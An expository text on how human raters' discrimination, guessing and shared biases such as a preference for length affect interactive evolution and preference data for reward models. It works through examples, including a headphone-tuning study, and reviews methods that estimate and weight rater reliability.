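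Even the corrected tests compare average scores, so they mainly detect changes in severity. When only discrimination had changed, they detected little, especially in small samples. Anchors can still reveal a loss of discrimination if analysts look at how well a rater separates them. Suppose experts gave three groups of anchors scores of 2, 3 and 4:

| Expert score | Rater's average in January | Rater's average in June |
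|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The rater's overall average is 3.0 both times, but the gap between the best and worst anchors has shrunk from 1.8 points to 0.8. If the rater's scores within each group vary as much as before, discrimination has fallen. If that variation has shrunk in the same proportion as the gap, the rater may just be using a narrower part of the scale.

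### What carries over to preference labeling

The lesson about discrimination should apply even more strongly to preference labeling, where severity cancels out of each choice. By the signal detection formula, a rater with a d of 4 picks the better of two items from neighboring classes 94% of the time, and a rater with a d of 2 does so 79% of the time, which more than triples the error rate. Cut-points matter again if raters also say how much better an answer is, because a rater can gradually become more willing to choose "much better" without perceiving anything differently.

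Raters can also change which qualities they value. A rater who starts to prefer short answers to thorough ones may discriminate as well as before, but on a different quality. Park's models have only one dimension of quality, so they would show this as a loss of discrimination if the other raters kept the old standard. If all the raters changed together, agreement would stay high and the models might miss the change. Developers could detect it by having raters judge old pairs again, particularly pairs of a shorter answer and a more thorough one.

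Preference training differs from essay scoring most in how quickly the material changes. Students' essays may improve a little from one year to the next, but preference training deliberately changes a model's answers, sometimes several times within a labeling campaign. If the answers become more alike in quality, raters will disagree more often even if they can discriminate as well as before. Park's simulations show that changes in the material can appear in a statistical model's estimates as changes in the raters, so developers shouldn't rely on fitting a more complicated model to the new comparisons.

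Old pairs provide a fixed point of comparison, but developers need to prepare them at the start of a campaign. They should have a second rater judge a random sample of pairs during the first weeks, because they can't collect those early judgments later. Suppose that six months later, raters choose "much better" for only 60% of the pairs that originally received that label. If second raters in the first weeks also chose "much better" for 60% of such pairs, nothing has changed, even though the original figure was 100% by definition.

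The saved pairs should include differences that raters could only just detect. If raters got 99% of the saved pairs right at the start, their discrimination could fall considerably before the score dropped much. Developers also need to check the answer key from time to time, so that they don't mistake disagreement with an outdated key for drift. New instructions may deliberately change which answer is better, and an answer about current events may no longer be correct.

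Estimates of individual raters are likely to go out of date, even with good anchors. The clinical exam suggests that a correction for a rater's severity may hold for only a month or two, and an estimate of discrimination could go out of date just as quickly. A developer who gives some raters more weight than others should therefore measure the raters again during a long campaign.

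## Interactive evolution when variants differ by less than the user can perceive

A user of interactive evolution can end up guessing within half an hour, even without getting tired or changing standards. As offspring replace other candidates, the population becomes more alike, and eventually the differences may be too small for the user to perceive. The user must still choose, and the program treats the choice as a preference.

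### When guessing does harm

Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to recreate a picture of a shoe over at least 10 generations. Many came close within a few generations, so the later generations contained many images that were essentially the same.

Takagi points out that outputs a user can't tell apart are psychologically the same, so the target of an interactive search is an area rather than a point. Once every candidate lies inside that area, it doesn't matter if the user guesses among them, and the user can stop.

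The search can stall when the candidates become alike but are still far from what the user wants. Suppose five headphone settings all have far too much bass, by nearly the same amount. The user dislikes them all but can't hear which has slightly less, so the choices don't lead the search towards less bass. The population has converged, as it would in a successful search, so convergence can't be used to detect the failure.

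Takagi also reports simulations in which evolutionary search coped well with the normal fluctuation of human ratings. This suggests that a search can recover from occasional mistakes if most choices are right. But when the user can't perceive the differences between variants, right choices hardly outnumber wrong ones, so the result is less reassuring there.

### Mutation size and the just noticeable difference

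A simple example shows how much small steps cost. Suppose a user wants a brighter picture, and the program keeps offering a challenger that is one step brighter or one step darker, with equal probability. The user picks the brighter picture with probability P. Half of the challengers are brighter, and the user accepts them with probability P. The other half are darker, and the user accepts them by mistake with probability 1 − P. The average gain per choice is therefore:

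½ · P · step − ½ · (1 − P) · step = step × (P − ½)

If the perceived distance (d′) grows in proportion to the step, the formula for two-way choices gives these results:

| Step, in just noticeable differences | Brighter picture chosen | Average gain per choice | Choices needed to gain one just noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.017 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.066 | 15 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 4 |
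| 2 | 91% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

Halving a small step cuts progress to about a quarter, because each right choice gains half as much and the user's advantage over guessing also halves. Large steps overshoot once the picture is nearly bright enough. But few users will make 60 choices for an improvement they can barely see, so steps smaller than one just noticeable difference are rarely worth offering.

Applying this rule is harder when a design has many parameters, because equal changes to two of them may not be equally visible. *Using evolutionary design to interactively sketch car silhouettes and stimulate designer's creativity* (2013) describes a way to compare how visible such changes are. The program stores each car's outline as 71 "genes", which describe the shape from its broadest features to its finest details. Changing genes after the tenth made no visible difference. To compare the first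 ten, the researchers changed one gene in a copy of a car, then asked the user to adjust a different gene in a second copy until both copies looked equally different from the original.

From these matches, they built a formula that predicts how similar two cars will look, from 0 to 100%. For 20 cars not used to build it, its predictions differed from users' similarity ratings by 4.5 percentage points on average. A program with such a formula could reject any offspring that looks too much like its parent before the user sees it. The formula predicts how similar two cars look, not whether people can tell them apart, so organizers would still need a forced-choice test to find the point at which people start guessing.

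Bontrager and colleagues instead let the user set the size of the mutations with a slider, ranging from no mutation to noise as large as the random numbers that produced the first images. Users who see no change can increase the size, but only if they realize that the mutations are too small and don't conclude that they have finished.

### Tuning headphones with 24 listeners

In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection*, Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues (2025) used interactive evolution to find out how consumers like their headphones to sound. Each candidate was a curve of ten numbers, all within ±3 dB, that set how loudly the headphones played each octave from 31 Hz to 16 kHz. The 24 listeners were students in Japan who reported normal hearing. The researchers set no other requirements and didn't test whether the listeners could hear differences of the size the program would produce.

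The program used differential evolution, a method that creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. It kept five curves and challenged each of them once per generation. To challenge a curve, called the reference, it picked three curves a, b and c at random and calculated a mutant:

mutant = a + F · (b − c), with F = 0.2

If a, b and c are at +1, +2 and −1 dB in some octave, the mutant is at 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 dB. Each of the challenger's ten numbers then came from the mutant with probability C = 0.7, and otherwise from the reference. The listener compared the two curves on a piece of music, with the overall loudness equalized and the positions randomized, by moving a slider between "A is better", "Same" and "B is better". The program kept the preferred curve and dropped the other, however small the stated preference. It updated the population after all five comparisons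 and ran for eight generations.

Because F is small, most of the difference between the two curves comes from a, not from b − c. If the reference is not one of the three chosen curves, the typical difference in an octave taken from the mutant is the population's standard deviation multiplied by √(2(1 + F²)), or about 1.44. The researchers report that this standard deviation, averaged over octaves and listeners, fell from 1.72 to 0.98 dB. The typical difference therefore fell from about 2.5 to 1.4 dB in the octaves taken from the mutant, which are about seven out of ten.

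Nobody knows whether these listeners could still hear the difference at the end. Ravizza and colleagues say there is little research on just noticeable differences for individual frequency bands in music, and that they can't tell how close their curves came to the limits of untrained listeners. If a listener needed a typical difference of 2 dB to choose reliably, the choices would have become unreliable once the standard deviation fell below about 1.4 dB, well before the end. The slider positions could have helped settle this, because more answers near "Same" in later generations would suggest that listeners were finding the difference harder to hear. The researchers recorded these positions for diagnostic purposes but do not report them.

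Some listeners may also have hurried. Sessions lasted 31.5 minutes on average, but the shortest took 6.5 minutes, including a final rating stage. That leaves at most about 11 seconds per comparison, which is shorter than the shortest music excerpt.

In the final stage, listeners rated their five surviving curves and a flat one. In a later experiment, 22 listeners rated the best-ranked evolved curve at 3.74 out of 5 and the starting curve at 3.51. The difference is statistically significant but small. Ravizza and colleagues suggest that either the search had not converged far or the starting curve was already close to what people like. The second explanation is plausible because the starting curve came from the middle of a range based on the best-rated curves in an earlier study.

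The higher rating is some evidence of a real shared preference, because randomly chosen curves should average out to roughly the starting curve. But the evolution may not have caused the improvement. If the researchers used the final ratings to pick the best curve, as they seem to have done, listeners could have improved on the starting curve just by rating five random curves and picking the best.

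### What a coin-flipping listener would produce

With the settings Ravizza and colleagues used, the spread should shrink even if listeners choose at random. Yet they treat the shrinking spread as further evidence that the method works. They expected it to shrink if listeners could hear the differences and had a stable ideal in mind, and wrote that with inconsistent answers, "convergence is not inherent".

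The reason is a formula that Daniela Zaharie published in 2002 to help users of differential evolution keep their populations varied. Vainioranta (2013), in *An Adaptive Differential Evolution Algorithm*, explains it and tabulates its square root, which applies to standard deviations. On average, creating a new population multiplies the variance by:

1 + 2F²q − 2q/m + q²/m

Here m is the number of candidates and q is the probability that any one number comes from a mutant. The term 2F²q is the variety that mutation adds. The other two terms together are the variety that the population loses when offspring of one candidate displace another. Biologists call this loss genetic drift. In a small village, some surnames die out by chance in the same way, even though nobody prefers the others.

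The formula doesn't include selection, but a coin-flipping listener is easy to add. This listener accepts half of the challengers, so a number from the mutant enters the population with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With q = 0.35, m = 5 and F = 0.2, the formula gives:

1 + 0.028 − 0.14 + 0.0245 = 0.9125

The variance falls by about 9% per generation, and the standard deviation by about 4.5%. Even if the user has no preference, the standard deviation falls from 1.72 dB in the first generation to about 1.25 dB in the eighth. This is a calculation from the published settings; Ravizza and colleagues do not report it.

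The calculation depends on whether the program can use the reference curve as a, b or c. The researchers' formula allows this, but standard differential evolution doesn't, and they don't say which version they used. *Linear Proposal Operators and Stochastic Search Geometry in SOMA and Differential Evolution* (2026) gives the exact average and spread of the mutants when the program excludes the reference, and using those values makes the population shrink faster. The calculation also depends on the number of curves, which the researchers' paper gives as five everywhere except in one caption that mentions eight.

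| Assumptions about the coin-flipping listener | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Five curves, seven steps | 1.25 dB |
| The same, with the reference excluded | 1.15 dB |
| The same, with eight steps instead of seven | 1.09 dB |
| Eight curves, seven steps, reference not excluded | 1.47 dB |
| Reported for the real listeners | 0.98 dB |

With five curves, guessing accounts for most of the fall. The true figures for a coin-flipper should be somewhat lower than those in the table, for two reasons. The program cut off any value outside the 3 dB limits, which reduces the spread a little. The researchers also averaged standard deviations, whereas the formula gives the average variance, whose square root is at least as large as the average standard deviation.

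The starting figure is also uncertain, because the paper's closing section gives the fall in spread as 1.85 to 0.99 dB. The 1.72 is more plausible, since numbers drawn uniformly from a range of ±3 dB have a standard deviation of 6/√12, or about 1.73. If the spread started at 1.85, the coin-flipper in the first row would end at about 1.34 dB.

The listeners may well have had real preferences that narrowed the population further than chance would, but the shrinking spread is weak evidence of that. Ravizza and colleagues also observed that the spread fell in every generation, by less each time, but the formula predicts the same pattern for a listener who chooses at random.

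The spread also depends on how often listeners accept a challenger, whatever their reasons. It would stay at 1.72 dB if a listener rejected every challenger and fall to about 1.07 dB if they accepted every one. A discerning listener who already had five good curves might reject most challengers and seem not to converge.

A larger F would have changed the baseline. Setting the formula equal to 1 shows that, for a coin-flipper with five curves, the spread shrinks on average unless F is at least √((1 − q/2)/m), or about 0.41. Vainioranta's tables show the same pattern for larger populations: with 20 candidates, the standard deviation falls by up to 2% per generation when F is 0.1 but grows by up to 20% when F is 0.5. The result would have been much more convincing if the spread had fallen by nearly half at a setting where guessing makes it grow.

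Other ways of breeding candidates can reduce a population's variation faster. In the car study, each child's genes were a randomly weighted average of its parents' genes. Even if the user grades cars at random, the children have on average two-thirds of their parents' variance. The program replaced 70% of the population in each generation, so without mutation the standard deviation would fall by about 12% per generation, and by about 70% over nine generations. The researchers recognized that averaging makes the population converge quickly and added mutation to counter this.

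### What reduces fatigue, and what it does to the differences

Organizers could try running more generations with larger populations, but users get tired. Most researchers working on the problem therefore try to get more out of each judgment. Some of their methods also make candidates easier to tell apart, while others may make them harder to tell apart.

Good evidence supports coarse rating scales. Takagi notes that nobody can reliably distinguish a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale, and that trying to is tiring. In tests with people, scales with few levels, such as five or seven, significantly reduced fatigue. Rounding the scores discards some information, but in simulations this noticeably slowed the search only after several tens or hundreds of generations, which is more than most users will complete.

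Coarse rating scales don't prevent users from exaggerating small differences. In *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping*, Wang and Takagi (2005) explain that users rate candidates relative to others in the same generation, so the best candidate in one generation may be worse than the worst in a later one. If users keep spreading their scores from 1 to 5 as the population converges, the same gap in scores represents a progressively smaller difference between candidates. Wang and Takagi correct for shifts between generations by comparing the scores of candidates that appear in both generations. This puts the scores on a common level but doesn't stretch or compress the scale.

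A model trained on the corrected scores predicted the user's ratings of 200 candidates and selected the 20 with the highest predictions. The search converged faster on all seven mathematical test problems, but these tests used a formula in place of the user.

Takagi describes a system that displayed candidates in order of predicted score. It performed well in simulation but did not significantly reduce users' fatigue. Another technique fitted a curve to the scores to speed up the early generations. It also worked on test problems but showed no significant benefit when people used it to draw faces.

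Predicting scores could also make the displayed candidates harder to tell apart. Some systems predict a candidate's score from its distance to candidates the user has already rated. If a program displays the ten candidates with the highest predicted scores out of 200, they will tend to be close to an earlier favorite, and so close to each other. A program can avoid this by requiring a minimum perceptual distance between the candidates it displays.

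Paired comparisons are easier than rating a whole population, especially for sounds, which users can't play side by side. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons for n candidates, but Takagi warns that it ranks all but the winner unreliably. *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* (Quiroz, Louis and colleagues) reviews a study of hearing aid fitting in which people needed about as many generations with paired comparisons as with the usual method, but found the comparisons easier.

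In *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009), Takagi and Pallez proposed a form of the method that Ravizza and colleagues later used. They tested it on simulated users with populations of 16. The method became significantly better than the alternatives after about 10 generations on a problem with three parameters, and after about 40 on problems with five, seven or ten. The headphone experiment by Ravizza and colleagues had ten parameters and stopped after eight generations. The two studies used different versions of differential evolution, but the simulations give little reason to expect an advantage that early.

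Quiroz and colleagues cut the number of judgments much further. Their program keeps a large population but shows the user only a few members, sometimes only once every several generations. The user picks the best, or the best and the worst, and the program scores the rest of the population by similarity to those picks. This required about a tenth as many judgments as a standard program with a small population. The users were again simulated, and the task was to evolve a string of 100 binary digits with as many ones as possible.

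A larger population should also reduce drift, because chance eliminates variety more slowly. It also matters which candidates the program shows. One method that Quiroz and colleagues tested sorts the population into clusters and shows one candidate from each. These should be easier to tell apart than the highest-scoring candidates, which are often near-copies of each other.

For sounds, two simpler changes worked in tests with people. Takagi reports that users did better when they could replay the best candidate so far at any time instead of having to remember it. They also did better when all candidates in a generation used the same sound sample and the next generation used a new one, than when the sample never changed or was picked at random for each candidate. Both changes probably make small differences easier to hear, as well as saving users effort.

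Finally, users should be able to stop when they feel finished, because their choices after that are mostly guesses. In *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork* (2019), people compared colorings for a fixed number of rounds. Some felt finished partway through, while others wanted to continue after the last round.

### A pre-test for interactive evolution

Before the first real session, organizers can check whether users perceive the differences the program will produce. They can run the program with random choices and save pairs of references and challengers from early, middle and late generations. Users then hear or see each pair and say whether the two are the same or different. Some pairs should be identical, so that organizers can correct for response bias. A listener who says "different" for 14 of 20 changed pairs and 5 of 20 identical ones hears some of the differences,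 while one who says it for 14 changed pairs and 12 identical ones is probably guessing.

If most users fail on the late pairs, organizers can increase the mutation size, start with a more varied population, or end the run earlier. In differential evolution, increasing the scale factor F may not be enough, because mutations still shrink as the members of the population become more alike. The program also needs a minimum step based on the just noticeable difference. Ravizza and colleagues suggest that F could be reduced near the end for fine-tuning, but this would make sense only if listeners could still hear the smaller changes.

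During the run, the program can repeat some earlier pairs with the positions swapped. Even users who pick the better candidate 75% of the time often contradict themselves, so telling them from guessers with 80% probability takes about 120 repeats, or five from each of 24 listeners. Five repeats are too few to judge an individual, but all 120 together can show whether the group was guessing by the last generations. Users who pass the same-or-different test but don't repeat their choices may hear the difference and not care about it, in which case larger mutations may not help.

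The last check is a control run that replaces the user's choices with random ones. A computer can complete thousands of these runs in the time one person takes for a session, and the results show how much the spread shrinks by chance under the same settings. The random choices should favor challengers as often as the real users did, since the acceptance rate affects the spread.

Organizers should also have people judge the designs from some control runs. In the final stage of the headphone experiment, listeners could have rated five curves from a coin-flipping run along with their own five. The 22 later listeners would then have compared the winners from both sets without knowing which was which. If the evolved curve had scored 3.74 and the control curve 3.70, the listeners' choices during the evolution would have added almost nothing to the score.

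Published studies seem to report such checks rarely, though this impression comes from a small number of studies, not a systematic count. Ravizza and colleagues report none of the three. Bontrager and colleagues came closer to testing discrimination. After the session, they showed each volunteer the images that volunteer had selected, in shuffled order, and asked for the best one, to see whether images had improved over time. They called this a crude measure.

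The coloring project included a rare blind control. Some sessions used random search and others used an algorithm that learned from the user's choices, and users didn't know which they had. Some felt tricked when they found out. This control tests whether the algorithm proposes better colorings than random search does, but the user's choices decide which coloring survives in both kinds of session. To test whether those choices matter, the researchers would have had to replace them with random ones.

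## How poor discrimination reaches a reward model, and how raters can be weighted

In interactive evolution, one user's random choices can decide the whole search. Preference training draws on many raters, so when they guess between answers they can't tell apart, their guesses partly cancel out. The reward model then needs more data. But if the raters all fall back on the same cue, such as length, the reward model learns to favor that cue.

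### Raters who guess

Suppose that raters who can judge a pair prefer the better answer with probability p, and that a share g of the labels are coin flips. The better answer then wins this share of the labels:

observed rate = (1 − g)p + g/2

With p = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the observed rate is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. The better answer still wins most comparisons, as it would with any share of guessing below 100%, because random guesses pull the rate towards 50% but not past it.

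Guessing shrinks the better answer's lead over an even split from 30 points to 21. Because the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of that lead, guessing multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − g)², or 2.04 here. For an 80% chance of showing at the 5% level that raters prefer the better answer, organizers would need about 42 labels instead of 19.

Guessing also compresses the reward scale, large differences most of all. If 30% of answers are guesses, an 80% preference is recorded as 71%, and the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 points to 0.90. An error so bad that 99% of able raters would reject it should lower the reward by 4.6 points, but the same rate of guessing reduces that penalty to 1.7. This matters if a policy can make up for one serious error with several small improvements.

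### Raters who share a cue

Now suppose that 40% of the labels come from raters who, like Cleo and Dev, always pick the longer answer. If the better answer is the shorter one, they never choose it:

observed rate = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48

The worse answer now wins, and more data makes this result more certain. The table shows how likely the better answer is to get a majority:

| Labels for the pair | If the 40% guess | If the 40% pick the longer answer |
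|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 45% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,001 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.01% |

The order flips once g, the share of labels from cue-followers, exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). If able raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time (p = 0.8), that threshold is 37.5%. For subtler differences it is lower, at 17% when p = 0.6 and 9% when p = 0.55. As models improve and their answers get closer in quality, a smaller group of cue-followers can flip the order.

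Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The same raters choose the better answer 88% of the time when it is the longer one. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs, their average accuracy is 68%, exactly what 40% guessing would give. But a reward model fitted to these labels rewards length as well as quality. The fitted gap between the better and worse answers is 1.99 points when the better answer is longer and −0.08 when it is shorter, which amounts to 0.96 points for being better and 1.04 for being longer. A policy could then gain slightly more reward by lengthening an answer than by improving it.

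Analysts who suspect that length influences ratings can estimate its effect and subtract it. This correction misses any cue they haven't thought of, and it can penalize longer answers that are better because they are more complete.

Labeling each pair many times doesn't help either. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that it takes 97 labels to measure the preference rate for one evenly split pair to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, which they consider unaffordable for a whole dataset. Even a developer who could pay for it would only get a precise estimate of the observed rate, which is 0.48 in the example.

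### Estimating reliability from the labels themselves

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. It uses current estimates of the raters' reliabilities to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, then uses those probabilities to update the estimates, and repeats. In the full version, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of every response for every true answer. The matrix can show, for instance, that a rater calls too many pairs a tie.

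A simpler version, with one reliability number per rater, can be worked by hand. In this version, the invented raters from the six-answer example compare all 15 pairs of answers and pick the one they think is more accurate in each. Ana and her equally perceptive colleague always agree. Ben, who guesses, agrees with them on 7 pairs. The calculation starts by giving every rater a reliability of 0.7 and treating either answer in a pair as equally likely to be better.

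On the 7 unanimous pairs, the probability that the shared choice is right is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

On the 8 pairs where Ben disagrees, the probability that the other two are right is:

(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.70

A rater's new reliability is the average probability that their choices were right:

- Ana and her colleague: (7 × 0.93 + 8 × 0.70) / 15 ≈ 0.81
- Ben: (7 × 0.93 + 8 × 0.30) / 15 ≈ 0.59

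After more rounds, Ana and her colleague approach 1 and Ben approaches 7/15, or 0.47. All three estimates are correct.

The same pattern of votes could come from Cleo, Dev and Ana. Cleo and Dev always agree because both follow length, and Ana agrees with them on 7 pairs. The calculation is therefore unchanged, and it gives Cleo and Dev a reliability near 1 and Ana 0.47, although only Ana can judge accuracy. No method that uses only these votes could tell the two panels apart.

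Known answers break the tie if there are enough of them. Suppose the organizers know the correct answers for three of the unanimous pairs and three of the disputed ones, and keep those answers fixed during the calculation. The result then favors Ana, but with only two known answers of each kind, it still favors Cleo and Dev.

Real panels are rarely this extreme, but the weakness also applies to milder cases. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which uses confusion matrices to evaluate AI systems, warns that its assumption of independent errors may fail when raters have correlated biases or influence each other. Raters who sit together and keep pace with each other, as the Setswana students seem to have done, could look more reliable for that reason alone.

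Dawid and Skene's method works well when annotators don't share the same errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three annotators per item, drawn from a mix of expert and mediocre annotators. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. The gap widened to 88.1% against 79.4% when annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, because the method's confusion matrix separates these two kinds of error, which a vote count can't do.

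Some projects combine the method with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for two AI classifiers. This constrains the results less than keeping the known answers fixed, because later rounds can move the values away from where they started.

### Adding the rater to the Bradley-Terry model

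There are at least two ways to add a term for the rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and flips a coin otherwise:

P(i preferred to j) = q × (Bradley-Terry probability) + (1 − q)/2

This is the guessing formula with a separate g for every rater. The other approach, from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiplies the reward gap by the rater's discrimination, γ:

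P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(r_i − r_j))

For a gap of one point, a rater with a γ of 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, one with a γ of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.1 does little better than guessing. A low q describes a careless rater who makes mistakes even on obvious pairs, whereas a modest γ describes an attentive rater who gets the obvious pairs right but struggles with subtle ones.

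In both models, a surprising choice counts heavily against a rater when the pair is easy and very little when it is close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes the same argument about AI judges and criticizes ordinary agreement rates for counting every pair equally.

Aczel and colleagues tested their model on human choices between images from 28 compression systems. Some raters had passed checks of their color vision, contrast sensitivity and display. The table shows how often each model named the same best system as the official leaderboard, over 10,000 resamplings of the raters:

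| Raters | Bradley-Terry without rater quality | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| Everyone | 75.3% | 99.3% |

When the model didn't account for rater quality, adding the unscreened raters gave worse results than using the screened raters alone. Estimating rater quality reversed nearly all of this loss, but it couldn't replace the screened raters. Without them, the model that estimated quality was right only 61.4% of the time. The gains were also limited to picking the winner, and the models performed almost identically on the full ranking. Two of the three researchers worked for the company that ran and funded the study, and that company sells this kind of evaluation.

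Xu, Tan and colleagues worked with AI judges rather than people. In simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from their model contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary model missed it increasingly often as data accumulated, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the ranking from ten AI judges correlated 0.996 with the human ranking when the judges were weighted by discrimination and 0.970 when they were weighted equally.

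The paper notes that γ measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is right. If most judges prefer long answers, the learned ranking will too, and the judge who most consistently prefers longer answers will get the highest γ. The paper leaves shared biases to future work.

### Weighting raters during preference training

Developers can also estimate raters' reliability while they train a language model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO first applies Dawid and Skene's method with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then drops the ties. For each remaining pair, it measures how strongly the raters agree, counting reliable raters more heavily,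 and gives contested pairs less weight in training.

The weighting is mild. With the published formula at its simplest setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, and an evenly split pair still gets 0.50. Dropping pairs probably matters more, since the share classed as ties rose from 12% under simple aggregation to 29% in one dataset and 32% in another.

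Huang and colleagues used datasets with real disagreement between human raters. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified raters. They trained two small open models with several forms of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from choices without a separate reward model. An AI judge compared the models' answers with those of a reference model. With MultiPref and Llama 3 8B, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate to 38.3%, from 35.6% with ordinary DPO. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%, and removing the weights lowered it to 37.5%.

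The other results were less impressive. On a benchmark of harder prompts, the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did slightly worse with RGPO under two of the three training methods. With the second dataset, HelpSteer2, one training method cut Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, which was still lower than before training.

HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one rater, even though the labels in that position could come from many different people. The method still helped in most comparisons, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from removing disputed pairs rather than from knowing which raters are reliable.

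Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *RE-PO*, where the model being trained helps to judge the labels. If η is the rater's reliability and p is the model's own probability that the chosen answer is better, the label is correct with probability:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a rater has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives both answers an equal chance of being better, the rater's label gets a w of 0.9. If the model gives the chosen answer only a 10% chance of being better, w falls to 0.5 and the label favors neither answer. When w is below 0.5, training favors the answer the rater rejected. The rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels.

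On MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The largest gain, 7 points, came on a dataset with no rater identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one rater. In a separate test with artificial random errors, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the real ones.

Random errors are easier to handle than errors that match the model's existing bias, though. A model that already favors long answers would give low weight to a correct label preferring a short one, and would lower its reliability estimate for the rater who gave it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong labels. They didn't see this in their experiments, which all began with models that already followed instructions well.

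### Cleaning the data and correcting the loss

Most public datasets don't identify raters, so developers often look for bad labels instead. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four existing datasets with a mixture of human and AI labels, without adding artificial noise. For each dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B separately on the cleaned and original data, then scored the outputs with a separate reward model.

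The most dependable method had six public reward models vote on each label and removed it if most of them disagreed. Reversing the same labels usually did harm:

| Dataset | Average reward, no cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

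Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as greetings or vague questions. In those pairs, neither answer was clearly better, so reversing the label couldn't help. They also found that some of the original labels were correct.

Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Cleaning lowered it in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. With a different training algorithm, even the best method failed on HelpSteer2, where the average fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Reward models both chose the labels and scored the result, so a bias they share would count as an improvement. If all six favor longer responses, they will vote to remove labels from people like Ana. Yeh and Li point out that these datasets have no true labels, so they can't say how many of the removed labels were wrong.

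Another option is to keep every label and change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that each label has its own probability ε of having been reversed:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A guess is right half the time, so a share g of guesses has the same effect as reversing a share g/2 of the labels. Earlier robust losses used one value of ε, the probability that a label is reversed, for the whole dataset. This loss predicts ε for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model rates the two answers. If ε is above 0.5, training can reverse the label.

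The method did very well on simulated errors. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a Llama model trained with the new loss picked the better answer in 78.9% of clean test pairs, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. But the simulation chose which labels to reverse with a formula based on the same kinds of features the method was designed around. The researchers limited the method to the length features in these tests so that it wouldn't match the simulation exactly, but it still looked for errors with the same type of formula, which real raters' mistakes may not follow. Without added errors, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, while its win rate stayed at about 67%.

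The loss would also miss the bias in the length example. Its length features are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, so it has no information about which answer is longer. It therefore can't distinguish labels that are right 88% of the time because the better answer is longer from labels that are right 48% of the time because the better answer is shorter.

### Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on

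If disagreement is a sign of noise, training on the pairs with the most agreement should help. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* with unusually rich human data. For each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure, 50 people chose the better example of standing, walking or running. The researchers trained policies on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement or a random selection. A score of 1 matches a policy trained on the task's true reward:

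| Pairs used for training | Running | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Random selection | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Highest agreement | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

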